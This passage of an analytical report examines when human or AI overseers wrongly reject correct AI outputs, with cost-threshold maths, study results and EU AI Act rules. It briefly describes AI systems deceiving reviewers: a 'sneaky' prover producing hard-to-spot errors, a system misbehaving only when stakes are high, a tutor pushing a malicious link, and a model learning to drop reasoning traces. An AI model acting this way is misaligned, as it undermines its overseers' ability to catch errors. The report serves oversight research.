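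If the checker's errors are random and the gap stays above zero, the model still receives more reward for correct outputs, and the errors mostly slow its learning. The number of attempts needed to detect a gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.70 requires about twice as many attempts as a gap of 1.

The gap can shrink sharply when a checker becomes more suspicious. In Jin and Chen's code-review experiment, GPT-4o's sensitivity and criterion on HumanEval imply a gap of about 0.71 when the model gave only a verdict, and about 0.27 when it also had to explain and fix any error. A developer using those verdicts for training would need roughly seven times as many attempts with the second prompt, even though GPT-4o caught slightly more bugs with it.

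The gap can also be negative. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw a chatbot's bare answers rejected correct ones more often than wrong ones, which makes the gap −0.11. Training on their verdicts would reward wrong answers to those questions more than correct ones.

Errors that follow a pattern can do damage even when correct answers earn much more than incorrect ones on average. Suppose a simple program marks answers against a key that lists "0.5", and doesn't count "1/2" as a match. A model that always writes fractions will earn nothing for solving this problem, so the reward won't reinforce the correct method. If the model sometimes writes decimals, training will push it to write them more often.

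The same thing happens with style. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers written in one style and 40% of equally correct answers written in another. The two styles earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, so the model can earn more by changing its style without becoming more accurate. If a developer keeps only the accepted answers, trains the model to imitate them and repeats the process, the favoured style becomes more common each round. A model that starts with an even mix would use the favoured style in 60% of its correct answers after one round, 77% after three and 88% after five, assuming it exactly copies the mix of styles in the accepted answers.

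Some preferences of this kind are useful, such as a preference for solutions that people can follow, but others could make a model harder to oversee. Based on Qwen's rejection rates in Chen and colleagues' restaurant test with no restaurant names in the reviews, the same correct recommendation would receive an average reward of 0.42 without a trace and 0.04 with the longest one. A model trained on those verdicts would probably learn to leave the trace out, though Chen and colleagues did not train a model this way.

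### When the author gives way

A wrong objection can also do harm outside training, if the model accepts it and changes a correct output to a wrong one. In Tanveer's review-and-revise study, Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers. Among those it rejected, its revisions made about 17% of the correct answers wrong and fixed about 22% of the wrong ones.

Those rates produced a gain because nearly half of the original answers were wrong. In the opening example, the reviewer rejects 95 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones. At the same rates, the author would fix about 9 wrong outputs and spoil about 16 correct ones. An author that could repair half of the 40 errors would still have to resist nearly four in five of the wrong objections to break even. As a model improves, a larger share of the objections it receives will be wrong, so its ability to defend correct answers matters more.

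### Who pays

A false rejection takes up somebody's time even if the correct output is kept in the end. If each rejected output in the opening example takes half an hour to redo, the organisation will spend 20 hours redoing the 40 incorrect outputs and 47.5 hours redoing the 95 correct ones.

Resolving disagreements also takes time, whichever side is right. In the British screening study, replacing the second reader with AI removed 45,602 readings but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. By these counts, the change saves time unless an arbitration takes more than about 25 times as long as an ordinary reading. But Warren and colleagues point out that different professional groups may do the two jobs, so the change could save time for one group while giving another more work.

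The person who makes a false rejection often suffers little of the harm. The recruiters in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so other managers dealt with the early departures. Defendants lose their freedom when judges detain them needlessly, and patients lose time for treatment when readers dismiss their cancers.

Legal liability could make overseers bear some of the consequences of false rejections. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's flag and the cancer appears a year later, the flag may be strong evidence against them in court. A radiologist who follows a wrong flag usually causes only an unnecessary recall, which is easier to defend. Fear of being sued could therefore lead radiologists to make fewer false rejections but accept more wrong flags, which would reduce the benefit of arbitration.

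Research on bail supports the idea that overseers think about blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. If so, a judge who overrules the algorithm gives up that protection.

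Electoral pressure did not seem to make judges better at choosing when to overrule an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges just about to face re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. This effect faded soon after the election, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

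## How to weigh false rejections against false acceptances

An overseer with a stricter standard catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. The best standard depends on how likely an output is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The rejection threshold

Suppose a reviewer thinks an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let C_A be the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection, each measured against the right decision about the same output. Accepting the output then costs p × C_A on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_R. Rejection is cheaper when p × C_A is greater than (1 − p) × C_R, which rearranges to:

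- reject when p > C_R / (C_R + C_A)

If false rejections and false acceptances are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject outputs that are more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold falls to 10%. A reviewer who applies the 10% threshold perfectly will reject outputs that are 85% likely to be correct, and most of those rejections will be false. Many false rejections therefore don't prove that a reviewer is too strict.

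Medicine has a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor who can't run further tests treats a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's choices how much worse they consider one error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (80/20).

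The same man would need two thresholds for an AI's advice. If the AI recommends a biopsy, wrongly accepting the advice means an unnecessary biopsy and wrongly rejecting it means a missed cancer. The cost ratio is 1/4, so he should reject the advice only if it is more than 80% likely to be wrong. If the AI advises against a biopsy, the consequences are reversed. The cost ratio is then 4, and he should reject the advice if it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a rule for sending an AI's classifications to human reviewers, because a single threshold for all outputs cannot account for it.

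### How strong the evidence must be

Reviewers rarely start with a probability for each output, but they may know roughly how often the AI is right. As in the broken-leg example, the strength of a sign of error is how many times more likely it is when the output is wrong than when it is correct. That example treated both mistakes as equally costly. With costs included, and *a* as the AI's accuracy, the rule becomes:

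- reject when strength of evidence > [a / (1 − a)] / cost ratio

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to appear if the output is wrong as if it is right. If a false acceptance is 10 times as harmful as a false rejection, that threshold falls to 1.9. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.19, so the reviewer should reject the output unless the evidence favours it by more than about five to one.

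We can convert this threshold into a criterion, c. In the bell-curve model, the strength of evidence at the reviewer's line is e raised to the power c × d'. The reviewer in the opening example has a d' of 2.12 and a c of +0.22, so the strength at the line is about 1.6. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this line is in the best position when the cost ratio is about 12 (19/1.6).

Telling reviewers how much worse one error is than the other may not be enough to change their threshold for accepting an output. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) give a formula for the expected value of any threshold, but also cite experiments in which people did not easily adapt their thresholds to the rewards and penalties.

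### When review pays for itself

A reviewer can be useful even if its threshold for rejecting outputs is badly set. Compared with accepting everything, the reviewer in the opening example prevents 40 false acceptances and adds 95 false rejections. Ignoring the expense of review itself, this is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as harmful as a false rejection. If it is between 2.4 and 12 times as harmful, the reviewer is still better than no review, but would do better to require stronger evidence before rejecting an output.

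The table shows what happens as the AI improves while the reviewer's ability stays the same. The last two columns assume a cost ratio of 20 and count savings in units of one false rejection. The "fixed line" keeps the detection rate at 0.80 and the false-rejection rate at 0.10, while the "best line" moves to the best position for each level of accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Wrong outputs caught per 1,000 | Correct outputs lost per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio | Saving, fixed line | Saving, best line |
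|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 2.4 | 705 | 719 |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 12 | 61 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 100 | 125 | −84 | 2.5 |

The reviewer with the fixed threshold is no worse at the job, but goes from very useful to harmful because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to reject. Higher stakes could justify the same behaviour. When the AI is 99.9% accurate, the reviewer would be worth having if a false acceptance did 200 times as much harm as a false rejection.

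Adjusting the rejection threshold also helps, but only slightly once errors are rare. At 99.9% accuracy, overseers using the best threshold catch only about 22% of the wrong outputs, and 1,000 reviews do as much good as avoiding two and a half false rejections. A review is therefore worth doing only if its burden is less than 1/400 of the harm from a false rejection.

The calculation may even overstate how well the reviewer performs, because the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983, recounted in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. Organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

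Chen and colleagues calculated a break-even point for the procedural traces in their restaurant test, using the results without restaurant names. They imagined 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Moving from no trace to a detailed one would cut false acceptances from 7 to 0 but raise false rejections from 195 to 300. Total mistakes would rise from 202 to 300, so the detailed trace would be worse if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. Because it adds 105 false rejections to prevent 7 false acceptances, it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

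That break-even ratio of 15 depends heavily on half the recommendations being wrong. If only 5% were wrong, the same rates would add about 200 false rejections and prevent 0.7 false acceptances, and the ratio would be about 285. The ratio is also imprecise, because a miss rate of 1.4% is about four missed errors in fewer than 300 judgments. If the overseers had missed two, the ratio would have been 30.

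### The price of review and the quality of the replacement

These break-even figures leave out the reviewer's time and assume that a rejected output gives way to something correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes both the time and the possibility of a wrong replacement. Suppose a system reads a figure from an invoice and has a probability *q* of being right. An error causes a loss L, a review costs c, and a reviewed figure is still wrong with probability r. (This c is a price, not a criterion.) Accepting the figure costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL, so:

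- review when q < 1 − r − c/L

If an error costs $100, a review costs $1 and 2% of figures are still wrong after review, then review saves money only when the system is less than 97% likely to be right. Above 98%, even free review would not save money. The paper adds that a fuller model may have to allow for delays, correlated errors and mistakes that reviewers introduce.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest cost at which human review of uncertain cases is still worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that an organisation with limited reviewing time should start with the cases where review has the largest expected saving, and that each additional case is then expected to save less.

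### When nobody knows the costs

Few organisations could say exactly how much harm a false acceptance does, but a rough range is often enough. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recommends comparing a medical test with two policies, intervening for every patient and intervening for none, over a reasonable range of thresholds. The test has to do better than both. The guide cites a prostate biopsy model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated their risk.

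For an overseer, the equivalent policies are rejecting everything and accepting everything. If the AI is 95% accurate, the opening reviewer beats accepting everything when the cost ratio is above 2.4. Out of 1,000 outputs, rejecting everything would lose 950 correct ones, while the reviewer loses 95 and accepts 10 wrong ones. The reviewer therefore beats rejecting everything when the ratio is below 85.5. A manager who is sure only that the ratio is between 5 and 50 can keep the reviewer, but can't determine the best threshold for rejecting outputs.

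People may also disagree about how bad each error is. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' model, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as another patient needs the probability of disease to be twice as high before accepting treatment. A job applicant and an employer could similarly disagree widely about how bad it is to reject a correct recommendation to hire, and the formula doesn't determine whose judgment should count.

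Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. For example, if only one in ten wrong outputs causes any loss, an organisation can define p as the chance that the output is wrong and use the average loss across all wrong outputs, or define p as the chance of a loss and use the full size of the loss. If it combines the chance of a loss with the average loss, it will understate the expected loss tenfold.

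When some wrong outputs do more harm than others and the reviewer can't tell which are which, the rejection threshold should be based on their average harm. Suppose half of all wrong outputs do 10 times as much harm as a false rejection and the other half do 190 times as much. The average is 100 times, so the reviewer should reject any output with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 9.1% and 0.5%, would give 4.8%, which is far too lenient.

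A mistake should count for more if it causes irreversible harm. This often favours rejection, because an organisation can delay a payment by a day but may never recover money it has sent. But a false rejection can also be irreversible, as it is for a defendant who is needlessly detained, or as it was for the Tupolev's crew, who had 36 seconds to follow the climb order.

### When past performance misleads

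The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. A reviewer's detection rate on test errors will overstate how many real errors they catch if the AI's real errors are ones that people also tend to make, as they often were in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. If the reviewer in the opening example caught only 40% of real errors, the break-even ratio would double to about 4.8.

Deliberate errors could be worse, because a model trained to deceive would produce errors that reviewers tend to miss, as the "sneaky" prover did in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. If the reviewer rejected only 10% of these outputs, the same share as for correct ones, review would be no better than rejecting at random. Its break-even ratio would rise to 19, and above that ratio, rejecting everything would be better than reviewing. The AI's past accuracy may also be a poor guide, since a system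 that misbehaves only when the stakes are high could have an excellent record on routine work.

Even an honest system can suddenly become less accurate when conditions change. EDPS cites a Tesla on autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, causing a fatal crash. This possibility can justify keeping a reviewer who seems wasteful most of the time. Suppose the cost ratio is 10 and the AI is normally 99% accurate. The reviewer in the opening example then adds a net cost of 19 units per 1,000 outputs. If the AI's accuracy falls to 90% during a bad spell, the reviewer saves 710 units per 1,000. Review therefore lowers the total cost if more than about 3% of outputs come from bad spells, assuming the reviewer's own rates hold steady.

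### Benefits beyond the single case

Catching one error may help an organisation prevent others. If a reviewer finds that an AI misreads one supplier's invoices, fixing the fault could prevent dozens of later mistakes. If each detection prevents nine more errors that would otherwise have got through, the break-even ratio at 99.9% accuracy falls from 125 to about 12. False rejections can reduce this benefit, because developers may respond by changing something that was working.

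Review also creates a record of who decided what, and people who prepare outputs may take more care if they expect somebody to check. These benefits don't always require checking every output before use. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests auditing a sample of decision logs and gives 10% as an example. Such an audit, done later, could provide much of the learning and deterrence without blocking any correct outputs, but it would come too late to stop an urgent error.

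### When a mistake could be catastrophic

If accepting a wrong output could kill thousands of people, the cost ratio might be in the millions and the rejection threshold about one in a million. Even a very suspicious overseer could then be worth having. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, an overseer who catches 90% of errors but rejects half of all correct outputs breaks even at a cost ratio of 555. The ratio for such a catastrophe is clearly far higher, even without a precise estimate.

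This is a strong argument when rejection is safe. If an AI agent asks to delete a company's backups, the reviewer can refuse and lose only some time. But many rejected outputs have to be replaced, and the replacement may also be wrong. Under the invoice formula, rejection is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds r + c/L. As the possible loss L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero but r doesn't. If the replacement is wrong 2% of the time, rejecting an output that is only 0.1% likely to be wrong makes the catastrophe 20 times as likely.

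Treating the loss as infinite does not solve this. The threshold would be zero, so the organisation could never accept an AI output with any chance of error, however good its reviewers were. If people doing the same work could also cause the catastrophe, accepting and rejecting the output would both have an infinite expected loss, and the organisation could not use the rule to choose between them.

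Rejecting too many outputs can also let more errors through. Chen and colleagues point out that an over-sceptical overseer uses up scarce reviewing time and erodes supervisors' trust. Suppose an automated overseer with the same error rates as the reviewer in the opening example screens 1,000 outputs from an AI that is 99% accurate. It flags 107 outputs, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and the staff have just enough time to examine all 107.

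A manager then makes the overseer more suspicious, so that it catches 95% of errors. If it is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, its false-rejection rate rises to about 32%, and it flags about 322 outputs, of which 9.5 are wrong on average. If the staff still examine only 107 of these, chosen at random, and release the rest, they will see only about 3 of the errors. If the organisation instead keeps the unexamined outputs blocked, it loses about 200 correct ones, some of which might matter for safety, such as a patch for a security flaw.

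### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and education. The article does not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadlines and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

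The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

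Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, wrongly overruling a correct output. The duty to support correct interpretation could prevent some false rejections, since a reviewer who misreads an output may wrongly reject it. The article's general aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights could also cover false rejections that endanger people. But these protections are indirect, and the article does not require anyone to measure or limit false rejections.

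One legal provision will probably increase false rejections. When certain systems identify someone from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to confirm a match raises the share of wrong matches rejected from 80% to 96%, and the share of correct matches rejected from 10% to 19%. If 95% of the matches are correct, the second reviewer is worth adding only if a false acceptance does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false rejection. That seems plausible if a wrong match could lead to action against an innocent person.

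*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on over-reliance may encourage providers to design systems that people overrule too often. This would harm the organisation using the system, and the people affected by its decisions could have their rights violated. As a possible justification, the paper suggests that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep decisions in human hands. It proposes that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on research into all the relevant biases. There is still time for this, because by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

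Penalising people for wrongly overruling a system could also deter them from justified overrides. EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation can avoid much of this deterrent effect by measuring false rejections without punishing individuals for them.

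Official guidance is clearer about the problem than the Act is. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), describes an "aversion bias", in which people reject a system's suggestions on principle, and warns that human intervention can make results worse. The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing every override, and having a way to resolve cases where a person disagrees with a high-confidence output.

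However, the checklist suggests measuring the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, neither of which measures how many overrides were mistakes. The opening reviewer overrides 13.5% of outputs and catches 80% of the errors. A reviewer who caught the same 40 errors but rejected only 10 correct outputs would override 5%, and a manager who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that the second reviewer was paying less attention.

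## Review designs that reduce false rejections

A review design can reduce false rejections by helping reviewers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, or merely by making them more willing to accept any output, so judging a design requires both its false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. Making reviewers more lenient is worthwhile if they were too strict given the harm each kind of error does, but an organisation can often get the same effect with less effort, for example by reviewing fewer outputs.

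### Evidence without a verdict

The clearest gain in sensitivity comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

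The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and online workers on 75.1%. The workers did better only where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several workers was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people and keeping the AI's ratings for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

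Nobody can overrule the AI on the other 1,638 sentences, so this design prevents both false rejections and corrections there. The published accuracies imply that the AI got about 125 of those sentences wrong, more than half of all its errors.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The table compares two of these with giving no help. Raters in the first two rows never saw the AI's verdict, so "rejection" there means that their answer contradicted it.

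| What raters saw | Correct AI verdicts rejected (F) | Wrong AI verdicts rejected (H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 28.7% | 61.5% | 0.85 | +0.13 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 20.7% | 64.0% | 1.18 | +0.23 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 14% | about 45% | 0.95 | +0.60 |

(The 45% and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.)

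The quotations reduced false rejections without reducing detections, so raters had become better judges. Adding the reasoning and verdicts reduced false rejections further, but mostly by making raters agree with the AI, including when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy did not prevent this. Quotations probably help because they give the reviewer something to check, as naming the restaurants did for the model overseers. They may help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may still have found the right web page.

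Giving raters raw search results without selected quotations made little difference, and neither did a "debate" in which they saw one AI argument for each side. When several people with quotations handled the uncertain sentences, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference when the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers. Unaided individuals were now right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing the AI's full output, with its confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with an accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. The researchers attribute the change to practice, although weaker raters may also have left the pool. In either case, a form of help that works for new reviewers may need testing again once they have experience.

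### Splitting the task into pieces

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing and assistance with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on more varied material, including graduate-level science questions, long stories, and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users. Routing sends the AI's uncertain cases to people, so it helps little if the AI is often confidently wrong. Here it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

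Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, GPT-5-mini broke each item into smaller questions, about nine on average, and answered them. These participants then supplied answers where the model was unsure, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

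| Help | Final answer right when the AI was right (46 items) | Final answer right when the AI was wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing two candidates therefore lowered the share of correct AI answers lost from 56.5% to 39.1%, while the share was 64.2% with the smaller questions. Xu and colleagues interpret the first result as over-reliance, because the candidates helped significantly only when the AI was right. But if the suggestions had misled people overall, accuracy should have fallen on the items that the AI got wrong, and it did not. On these figures, two candidates reduced false rejections with no measurable loss of accuracy on those items. The effect on sensitivity is unknown, since many items had more than two possible answers and a person could reject one wrong answer but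 give another.

Splitting the task into smaller questions worked worst on the deception transcripts, where every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini wrote ten smaller questions on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Participants had little chance to notice the omission because the model answered nearly all of the questions itself with high confidence.

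Splitting a question into parts worked better when the question chained several facts together, such as identifying a politician from two separate dates. On these questions, 55% of final answers were right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a similar method was also associated with fewer false rejections, but people corrected fewer of the model's errors too. How well splitting works seems to depend on whether the answers to the parts settle the original question.

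### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues recommend a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer. This means nobody has to abandon an answer they have already given. In the same datasets, people abandoned their own answer for correct AI advice only 34% of the time.

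Across the ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 points. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, using the tree for 1,000 decisions would lead to about 80 fewer mistakes where the AI was right and 27 more where it was wrong. The tree is the better choice unless a false acceptance does more than about three times as much harm as a false rejection.

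Most of this gain comes from a change in criterion. In disagreements, the second person rejected 29% of correct AI answers and 47% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.48 and a criterion of +0.31. People taking advice had a sensitivity of 0.43 and a criterion of −0.63. The tree barely improves people's ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, but it removes their strong tendency to stick with their first answer.

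On the rounded figures, the tree resolves about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for people taking advice. Always accepting the AI's answer would do about as well as the tree, so an organisation free to automate might gain nothing from the tree on average, though the comparison varies by task. The tree makes more sense where the law or the public expects a person to approve each decision, or where people are about as good as the AI.

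The tree also takes more labour, since it required a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews. Disagreement occurred in about a third of cases on average, so avoiding one mistake takes roughly seven extra judgements.

The tree's performance depends heavily on the second person, who acts as tiebreaker. With a high-performing tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for low-performing first judges and 5.6 points for high-performing ones. With a low-performing tiebreaker, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and use senior doctors only for disagreements. The tree helps little if nobody can do the task well. On the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, three forms of explained AI advice beat the tree.

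These results come from recombining decisions people had already made, not from a live trial. Real tiebreakers would know that every case they saw was disputed, which might change how they judged.

### Choosing what to automate and what to show

Automation and advice can be combined in too many ways to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for using one set of measurements to predict which combinations will work. The method applies to yes-or-no questions and needs an AI that gives calibrated probabilities.

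Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at *x*. If the organisation simply takes the likelier answer, it will be right in a proportion max(x, 1 − x) of such cases. The researchers show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each level. They call this V(x), and it is all the method needs to know about people. (Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic.) The rule is then:

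- automate when max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise ask a person

In an online experiment, 1,501 people checked statements drawn from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so asking them was useful. When it was 81%, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. People did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

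V also shows how much to tell people. If half the cases have a probability of 24% and half 81%, people who see the exact figures are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. People who see only the overall average of about 52% should be right about 63% of the time. V curved upwards like this across its whole range, so under this method, people should see the exact probability on every case they handle.

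Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
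| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements. Dividing the work between the AI and people was more accurate than either the AI alone or people with full advice. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no significant difference, so an organisation could skip the advice and keep nearly all of the benefit.

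The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the AI handles. This assumption was not exactly true. People working without AI did better than predicted, probably because the cases that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. The predictions were still within 1.6 points of the results.

The published results give overall accuracy, not separate rates for false rejections and false acceptances. In the automated range, the design removes every false rejection reviewers would have made, but also every correction, so a gain in accuracy means only that the false rejections outnumbered the corrections. If one error does more harm than the other, the designer can apply the same reasoning to expected harm instead of accuracy.

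In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would be right on 83.0%. The best design would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and be right on 86.7%. These predictions are based on how earlier participants responded to a weaker model, but they suggest that as AI improves, routine human review of its confident answers can reduce accuracy.

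### Letting people adjust the output

A reviewer who can only accept or reject an output may reject it over a small doubt. Follow-up experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that letting reviewers edit outputs could help. People who could modify an algorithm's forecasts even slightly were more willing to use it, and their forecasts improved. Having some control seemed to matter more to them than how much they had.

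For numerical outputs, capping how far a reviewer can change the AI's answer limits the harm from a mistaken change. A reviewer who can move a forecast by at most 5 points can't make a perfect forecast wrong by more than 5, but also can't fully correct one that is wrong by 40.

A reviewer can't slightly adjust a yes-or-no output, but an organisation could limit the number of overrides. The reviewer in the opening example rejects 135 of 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong and 95 correct. Suppose a manager allows only 50 rejections and the reviewer uses them on the outputs that look most wrong. In the bell-curve model, those 50 will include about 28 wrong outputs and 22 correct ones. The limit prevents 73 false rejections and adds 12 false acceptances, so it reduces total harm unless a false acceptance is more than about six times as harmful as a false rejection. The limit forces the reviewer to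 be more lenient but doesn't change their sensitivity. It could be dangerous if the AI's error rate rose, because far more than 50 outputs might then be wrong.

### An AI that sometimes stays silent

Some AI systems withhold advice when they are unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, usually saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI advised every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" for two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

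Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance on those last two tasks was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with occasional silence. Among the others, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, which was not a significant difference. Occasional silence could therefore reduce false rejections by confident specialists but not by novices, and it might even make novices slightly less receptive.

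Rejecting the advice was sometimes harmless, because each problem had two good answers and the AI often recommended the one a person had not chosen. Cases where the person's first choice was bad are more informative. In these, self-rated experts who received constant advice rejected about 43% of recommendations early on and 59% later, while those who experienced the silences rejected 39% and then 33%. The silences seem to have done more to prevent a fall in acceptance than to raise it, though these percentages come from small numbers of decisions.

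Wolczynski and colleagues argue that silence saves experts the effort of comparing another recommendation with their own view. Experts did report less mental effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But this reduction explained only an estimated 2 or so percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the difference must have another explanation.

The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment could not measure how often people catch wrong advice. People who had become more willing to accept any advice would have produced the same result. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would withhold its least reliable advice. The remaining advice would then be more accurate, so accepting it more readily would be easier to justify.

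### Warnings that may go too far

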